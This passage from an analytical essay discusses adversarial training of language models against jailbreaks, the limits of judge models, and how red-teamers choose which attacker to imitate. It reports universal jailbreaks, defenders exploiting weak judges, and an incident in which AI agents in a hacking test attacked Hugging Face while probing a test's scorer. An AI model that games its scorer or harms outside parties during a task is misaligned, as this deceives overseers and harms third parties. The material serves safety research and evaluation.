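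MAGIC first teaches its attacker from examples of 20 ways of rewriting requests, then alternates between training the attacker and training the defender. On Qwen 7B, it reduced harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests from 70 to 20 percent, compared with 44 percent for Self-RedTeam, and the model still answered 97 percent of the harmless ones. So a zero-sum reward doesn't have to produce gibberish. But the model that judged these responses was also the judge in MAGIC's training, which may make MAGIC look better than it is. With a different judge and attacks that adapt to the defender, MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller. Two attacks that rewrite requests in readable text succeeded 25 and 36 percent of the time against MAGIC, compared with 32 and 40 percent against Self-RedTeam.

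The experiments with parts of MAGIC removed are more surprising.

| Version of Qwen 7B | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered | Quality of answers, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Trained without an attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Trained against a fixed attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
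| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The full game produced more harmful answers than the simpler methods, but it improved the defender's judgement about which requests to refuse, presumably because the attacker also practised making harmless requests look harmful. That may be the more valuable result for a developer who has to weigh safety against usefulness, though it isn't the one the theorem is about. The improvement was also less complete in a larger model with 14 billion parameters, where MAGIC's score for answer quality fell from 38 to 31 percent.

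### When training stops short of equilibrium

Both safety theorems describe an equilibrium but don't show that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues say so, and Wen and colleagues accept that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for a language model. Under simplifying assumptions, Paulus and colleagues prove only that their game has a single equilibrium, and they don't claim that the defender is safe at that equilibrium.

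The theorems' guarantees can weaken gradually when training falls short. Suppose training stops at a point where some prompt can lower the defender's average score to −0.05, with unsafe responses worth −1. If the only safe response to that prompt is a refusal worth 0, the defender gives an unsafe response 5 percent of the time. If safe responses are instead worth 1, the rate could be as high as 52.5 percent, because the safe responses offset the unsafe ones in the average. A developer who knew the shortfall could calculate such limits, but measuring it requires finding the most damaging prompt, which is the problem the attacker was supposed to solve.

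The contest between the two models can stabilize while the shortfall is still large. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and concluded that the game had gradually reached an equilibrium. The same pattern would also appear if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. They also report that the attacker's ability to explore depends heavily on its initial training. Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless responses almost 100 percent of the time against its own attacker, but the finished models gave harmful answers to between 21 and 54 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, all of which an equilibrium defender should have handled safely.

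The guarantee for each response also fails in a more basic way. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, so some unsafe responses can always occur. Training preserves this, because all three methods penalise the defender for moving too far from the original model. Paulus and colleagues give a formula for the best response under such a penalty, in which a response's new probability is proportional to

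original probability × exp(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. They set β to 0.1. If a safe and an unsafe response were equally likely at first, and the safe one scores 1 more, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. That is a large improvement, but a system that received a million such requests would still give about 45 unsafe responses. For MAGIC's theorem to be useful in practice, it has to mean that unsafe responses become rare.

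### When the judge is wrong

Even at an exact equilibrium, the theorems guarantee only a score assigned by a judge model. Suppose the judge correctly labels 98 percent of harmful responses but always misses one kind, such as harmful advice in the form of a story. Training then neither penalizes the defender for giving such advice nor rewards the attacker for asking for it. An outside attacker who discovers the gap can use it every time, so the judge's low average error rate does not limit how often that attacker succeeds.

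Robey and colleagues found the same mistake in image classifiers, where the attacker maximised cross-entropy instead of looking for errors. In this case, the attacker looks for what the judge labels harmful rather than for actual harm, so a better search doesn't help with harm that the judge can't detect. When the judge labels harmless answers as harmful, the defender learns to refuse too much.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that Self-RedTeam's improvements are not just an artefact of its judge. Training with a different judge improved 8 of 11 safety measures slightly further, and separate judges also found fewer harmful answers when the models faced new attacks. The models are therefore probably safer on average, but we can infer little from an average about whether they still have a gap that an attacker can find and reuse.

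In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues found signs that models learn to exploit a weak judge. When the judge scored responses one at a time, both models earned higher rewards during training, but the finished defender gave harmful answers to 14 percent of HarmBench's requests instead of 5 percent. A developer who looked only at training rewards would therefore have chosen the worse defender. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues take as a possible sign of the same problem.

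## Whether red-teaming must assume the worst-case attacker

However a developer trains an AI system, somebody may still find a gap in its defences. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system as an adversary would. They have to decide which adversary to imitate. One view is that it must be the most capable attacker possible:

1. Attackers see the defence and adapt to it.
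2. Their aims are unknown and varied.
3. They can try many times and need only one success.
4. The harm from a success may be severe.
5. Therefore, only a test against the most capable attacker supports a claim that the system is safe.

This conclusion applies to safety claims. Developers also use red-teaming to choose between repairs and to estimate how much harm a system is likely to do, and they may need to assume a different attacker for each purpose.

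### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt, and researchers have often overturned encouraging results from fixed tests by using attacks designed for the specific defence. If a system refuses every request on a published list, an attacker can try requests that aren't on it.

That is a reason to test with attackers who adapt, but they don't have to be the most capable ones, since a novice can also change his approach after each refusal.

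Attackers who fail with one model can also adapt by switching to another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, and that some are quick and cheap to break. A developer whose model withstands attack can still truthfully claim that it is safe, but she may have prevented less harm than her test results suggest, because the attackers may succeed with another model.

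### One success in many tries

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 of the requests an attacker might make, chosen at random. The chance that a test of 1,000 requests misses the problem is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 percent. But attackers who make 10,000 requests between them have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

| Number of requests | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
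|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The same table applies to testers, who would find the problem 95 percent of the time with 30,000 requests. Attackers have the advantage because there can be so many of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Attackers' requests don't have to be skilful, so this gap in volume is at least as good an argument for larger tests as for testing with more capable attackers.

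An attacker may need more than one harmful answer. Somebody trying to build a weapon probably has many questions. If he needs answers to 30 of them, and each takes 10,000 tries on average, he has to make about 300,000 requests. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker also needs about 15,000 accounts.

A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines it as an easy way of changing any question so that the system answers as though it had no safeguards. An attacker who finds one does not need to get lucky again, and can share it with people who could not have found it themselves. So the claim that attackers need only one success holds for universal jailbreaks, but often not for isolated failures.

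A model with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can still fail every time on one particular request, just as a judge model with a low average error rate can still be unreliable on certain kinds of input.

Jones and colleagues estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it produced none in testing. They use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set of requests. They assume that −log *Q*(*n*) falls by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold, where *Q*(*n*) is the probability level that only 1 request in *n* reaches.

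For example, suppose the most dangerous request in 100 works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of tries has fallen from 10^6 to 10^4, so the exponent has fallen by a third. It should fall by another third, to about 2.7, for the most dangerous request in 10,000, which would then work about once in 460 tries. For the most dangerous in 100,000, the forecast is about once in 60.

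The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the largest probability among 90,000 requests, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across their settings, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They assumed that attackers don't adapt and that requests after release resemble those in the test. The method therefore forecasts the worst request in a larger sample of the same kind. That request could be much less harmful than one a determined attacker comes up with.

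### Unknown aims and severe harm

A developer can test whether her system gives out instructions for a weapon without knowing why anybody would want them. She mainly has to know which outcomes to worry about. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure. It also tells developers to state what they assume about attackers' intentions and about their skills, which may range from a novice's to an advanced group's. Developers who follow this advice look for the worst outcome without assuming the worst attacker.

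Red-teamers should also consider intentions that aren't hostile. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents wanted a passing score, and the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product, like the owner's distress in a car theft.

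An adversary can therefore do serious harm even when its aims are not opposed to the victim's. A red team that imitated only malicious people would probably have missed this. A worst-case test could have missed it too, because such a test covers only the attackers and targets that somebody thought to include, and in this case the attackers were the systems under test.

The severity of the harm affects how much evidence a developer needs. Severity alone does not justify planning for the worst case, since Rawls sets two other conditions. It matters for testing partly because the most severe harms tend to be rare and so are hard to find by sampling. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

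Kaur's method compares two hypotheses about a system, for example that its failure rate is 1 percent and that it is half that. A clean result, with no failures in *n* independent trials, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*,

where *p* is the higher rate. When *p* is 1 percent, 458 clean trials are enough to cut the odds to a tenth. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 46,000. A clean test of 1,000 requests would reduce the odds of that rate by only about 5 percent.

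Kaur says that clean results are stronger evidence than single failures when harm is fairly common. But with 520 prompts, we would expect about 5.2 failures at a rate of 1 percent and 2.6 at half that rate. A single failure is then also evidence for the lower rate, so both results make the system look safer.

### Supporting a claim of safety

A safety claim is testable only if it specifies which attackers the system is safe against. If a developer claims that her system won't help novices build a weapon, the test needs attackers at least as capable as any novice, but they don't have to match a national intelligence service. The claim is then about the worst case within a stated set of attackers, as in robust commitment.

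*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss before its release, set limits on the attacker it considered. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and alter it. The researchers trained it further to remove its refusals and make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, his own data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

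Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others, and about the same on average in outside biology tests. It seemed to add little or nothing to what attackers could already do in biology with other open-weight models. The researchers hadn't altered those other models in the same way, so they had probably underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

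A test like this is most useful when the attacker fails. If somebody with millions of dollars and OpenAI's training methods can't make the model dangerous, an amateur is unlikely to manage it. If the well-funded attacker succeeds, though, we still don't know whether an amateur could. OpenAI would then have had to test weaker attackers or withhold a model that might have been safe in practice.

A system that withstands an attack by experts may still fail against other attackers, because attackers can't all be ranked from weak to strong. A large crowd may find a flaw that a small expert team missed.

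Clymer and colleagues don't require the red team to match the worst-case attacker in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some level. In their example, the developer worries about novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. She recruits a red team with at least the same resources and pays its members well for success. They must be more competent than individual novices on average, but not better than every novice. She also keeps testing after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses, and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month.

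The month is an arbitrary figure, but Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation in which somebody suddenly finds a universal jailbreak. Novices need a long time to turn the system's help into large-scale harm. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the risk therefore takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, which gives the developer time to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

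This reasoning doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also fails if an attacker can do great harm with a few requests, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Both cases strengthen the argument for testing against very capable attackers before release.

Developers may be unable to hire red teams as capable as the worst-case attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which considers attempts to steal a model or sabotage an AI company's work, says that commercial red teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and some leading cyber-capable institutions, but that the most capable attackers far exceed them. A company that passes such a test has little assurance against those attackers, and may have a false sense of security if it restricted what the testers could try.

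A deeper objection, and a correct one, is that a finite search cannot prove that a system has no failures, so a developer cannot use one to claim that no attack would succeed. But a search that finds no failures is still evidence of safety if it would probably have found one in an unsafe system and probably not in a safe one.

Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of

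(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

Someone who thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent. Getting the same evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a failure, if an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 tries and a safe one half as often.

These rates are illustrative, and a developer would find it hard to measure them for a real red team. She also can't multiply the evidence by repeating the campaign unless the attempts are reasonably independent, because a second team with the same training and ideas may miss the same flaw. And if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, any number of clean tests may provide little evidence of how it behaves in use.

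In Kaur's framework, an attacker can also be too strong to be informative. If a campaign would break 90 percent of safe systems and 90 percent of unsafe ones, its result doesn't help tell them apart, whether or not it succeeds. Testers therefore need to be strong enough to break the systems the developer wants to rule out, but should usually fail against the ones she would accept.

### Ranking repairs

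Suppose a developer who has found a weakness can either add a filter that blocks common attacks or retrain the model. She measures how often two kinds of attacker succeed after each fix.

| | Novices who succeed | Experts who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40% | 90% |
| Filter | 5% | 90% |
| Retraining | 30% | 60% |

A test against experts alone would favour retraining and make the filter look useless. But if 95 of every 100 attackers are novices, about 9 of the 100 will get past the filter and about 32 will get past the retrained model. Retraining then prevents more harm than the filter only if a successful expert does at least 16 times as much harm as a successful novice.

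That is plausible for some harms. But the experts may publish their methods, and novices might then succeed against the filter as often as experts do. The developer has to judge how the attacks will spread as well as who is attacking now.

Testing against a worst-case attacker can also fail to rank the versions of a system. If the attacker can break every version, they all get the same score. Maximin has the same problem when a target cannot be defended. Testing against a weaker attacker might show that one repair makes an attack take ten times as much effort.

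Even with weaker attackers, the success rates may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A success rate estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack will succeed, so testers must specify what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and the conditions under which they work, including their resources and information. Testers also need a human or automated judge that applies the definition of success accurately.

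The number of attempts can easily reverse a ranking of systems by safety. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A developer who reports the 63 percent figure may think this system is less safe than one that fails 20 percent of the time on a single try, even though the second system fails 20 times as often per try.

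Chouldechova and colleagues compare giving attackers unequal numbers of tries to running a medical trial that follows one group of patients for three years and another for two. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make the survival rates comparable. Similarly, testing against a more capable attacker doesn't help rank repairs if he gets 100 tries against one version and one try against another.

The developer may also want to know whether two repairs work well together. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says that testing safeguards separately helps locate particular weaknesses, while testing them together shows more clearly how the system will behave in use. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks. Together they miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks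 that both filters miss, so the combined test should include such an attacker even if the separate tests don't.

### Estimating expected harm

A developer estimating how much harm a system will do needs to know what real attackers would do with it and what they could do without it. Red-teaming often leaves out both. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as the system produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it. Reports also rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

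Clymer and colleagues give a method for connecting the two. Experts estimate the number of misuse attempts per year, *a*, the damage from each success, *D*, and how long attackers are willing to spend, which has the distribution *f*(*t*). They also estimate the probability of success after time *t*, both without the AI system, *p*₀(*t*), and with it, *p*₁(*t*). The expected harm that the system adds per year is then

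*aD* × [ ∫ *p*₁(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* − ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ].

(One of the paper's formulas uses the probability with the system where it should use the probability without it, which seems to be a slip.)

The red team's job is to find out how much time the safeguards add to an attack. If the safeguards add eight weeks to four weeks of work, an attacker has the same chance of success after 12 weeks as he would have had after four weeks without them.

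Suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, and that half of them give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Here is an illustration:

| | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance of success after 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| AI system without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 3 |
| AI system with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |

The system adds 0.4 successes a year with safeguards and would add 2.9 without them. Suppose, however, that the developer had used a red team of leading experts, who got past the safeguards in an afternoon. If she entered that time into the model, the safeguards would appear to make almost no difference, and she would overestimate the added harm about sevenfold. Her estimate would be right only if novices could get hold of the experts' methods. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to search the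 internet and even black markets for jailbreaks, as a novice might.

An expected-harm estimate does not need to assume a worst-case attacker, and doing so can make the estimate badly wrong. The error grows when a developer makes several cautious assumptions at once. If she triples her best estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, the estimated harm becomes 27 times as large. Clymer and colleagues accept some caution because the figures are so uncertain, but they warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

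The most capable attacker may gain the least from the system. Suppose the system would raise a state laboratory's chance of making a weapon from 90 to 91 percent, and a skilled amateur's from 1 to 10 percent. The laboratory is more dangerous, but the system adds nine times as much to the amateur's chance. Wallace and colleagues' imagined attacker fits this reasoning, since somebody who could train a model like gpt-oss from scratch would have gained little from its release.

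Different tests suit different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods for assessing misuse and notes that each rests on different assumptions about the attacker. The methods are automated testing, such as a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories; red-teaming by experts who play the adversary; and human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to the model with people who don't. A trial with novices measures quite directly how much the model helps novices, but it may reveal little about how much the model helps trained virologists.

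### What the guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in 2025, sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they must stop and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red-teaming and other sources, with third parties collecting or checking it.
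4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

These steps are compatible with a worst-case test but don't require one. In a January 2025 draft, the American standards agency NIST similarly said that the risk of misuse depends on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints as well as on the model.

Guidance of this kind lets developers choose the attacker, and they could make almost any system pass by choosing a weak enough one. Worst-case testing has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the set of attackers it considers. A developer who claims to have tested the "worst case" can hide that choice. If the claim is instead that the system was tested against novices with less than $30,000, an outside reviewer can ask what happens when an attacker has more, and can dispute the limit.

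*AI Security Priorities* says that there are no general standards for top-level red-teaming calibrated to different threat models, so AI companies lack a reliable way to let outsiders verify their defences against the most advanced attackers.

### Attacks that nobody would make

Testers who always imitate the strongest attacker may spend their time on attacks that nobody would make. In 2016, Herley raised this objection to worst-case security against financially motivated crime. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about language models, where they think red-teaming research as a whole has set the wrong priorities. They want researchers to put realistic threat models first, and to give clear product safety specifications priority over abstract social biases or ethical principles when testing.

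The objection is convincing for ordinary fraud. If finding a way past a safeguard costs $100,000 and an attacker could steal at most $5,000 with it, a developer has more important flaws to fix. But she should check whether the same method would work against many victims. At $5,000 each, 1,000 victims could bring in $5 million.

It is harder to estimate how much attackers would spend if they don't want money, because no resale price sets a limit. A developer might look at their past attempts, but they could have hidden their aims, and new tools may let them do things they had never tried. Within a year, amateurs may be able to carry out attacks that now require an expert. A developer who can change her safeguards quickly could wait for signs that this is happening. If she is about to release an open-weight model, she has to consider attackers who may use it years later.

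She can avoid some of the argument over which attacker is realistic by measuring how much an attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and type of risk. If the cost is $50,000, a novice with less than $30,000 probably can't find one alone, but a criminal group might. However, if someone else finds the jailbreak first and publishes it, the novice may pay nothing.
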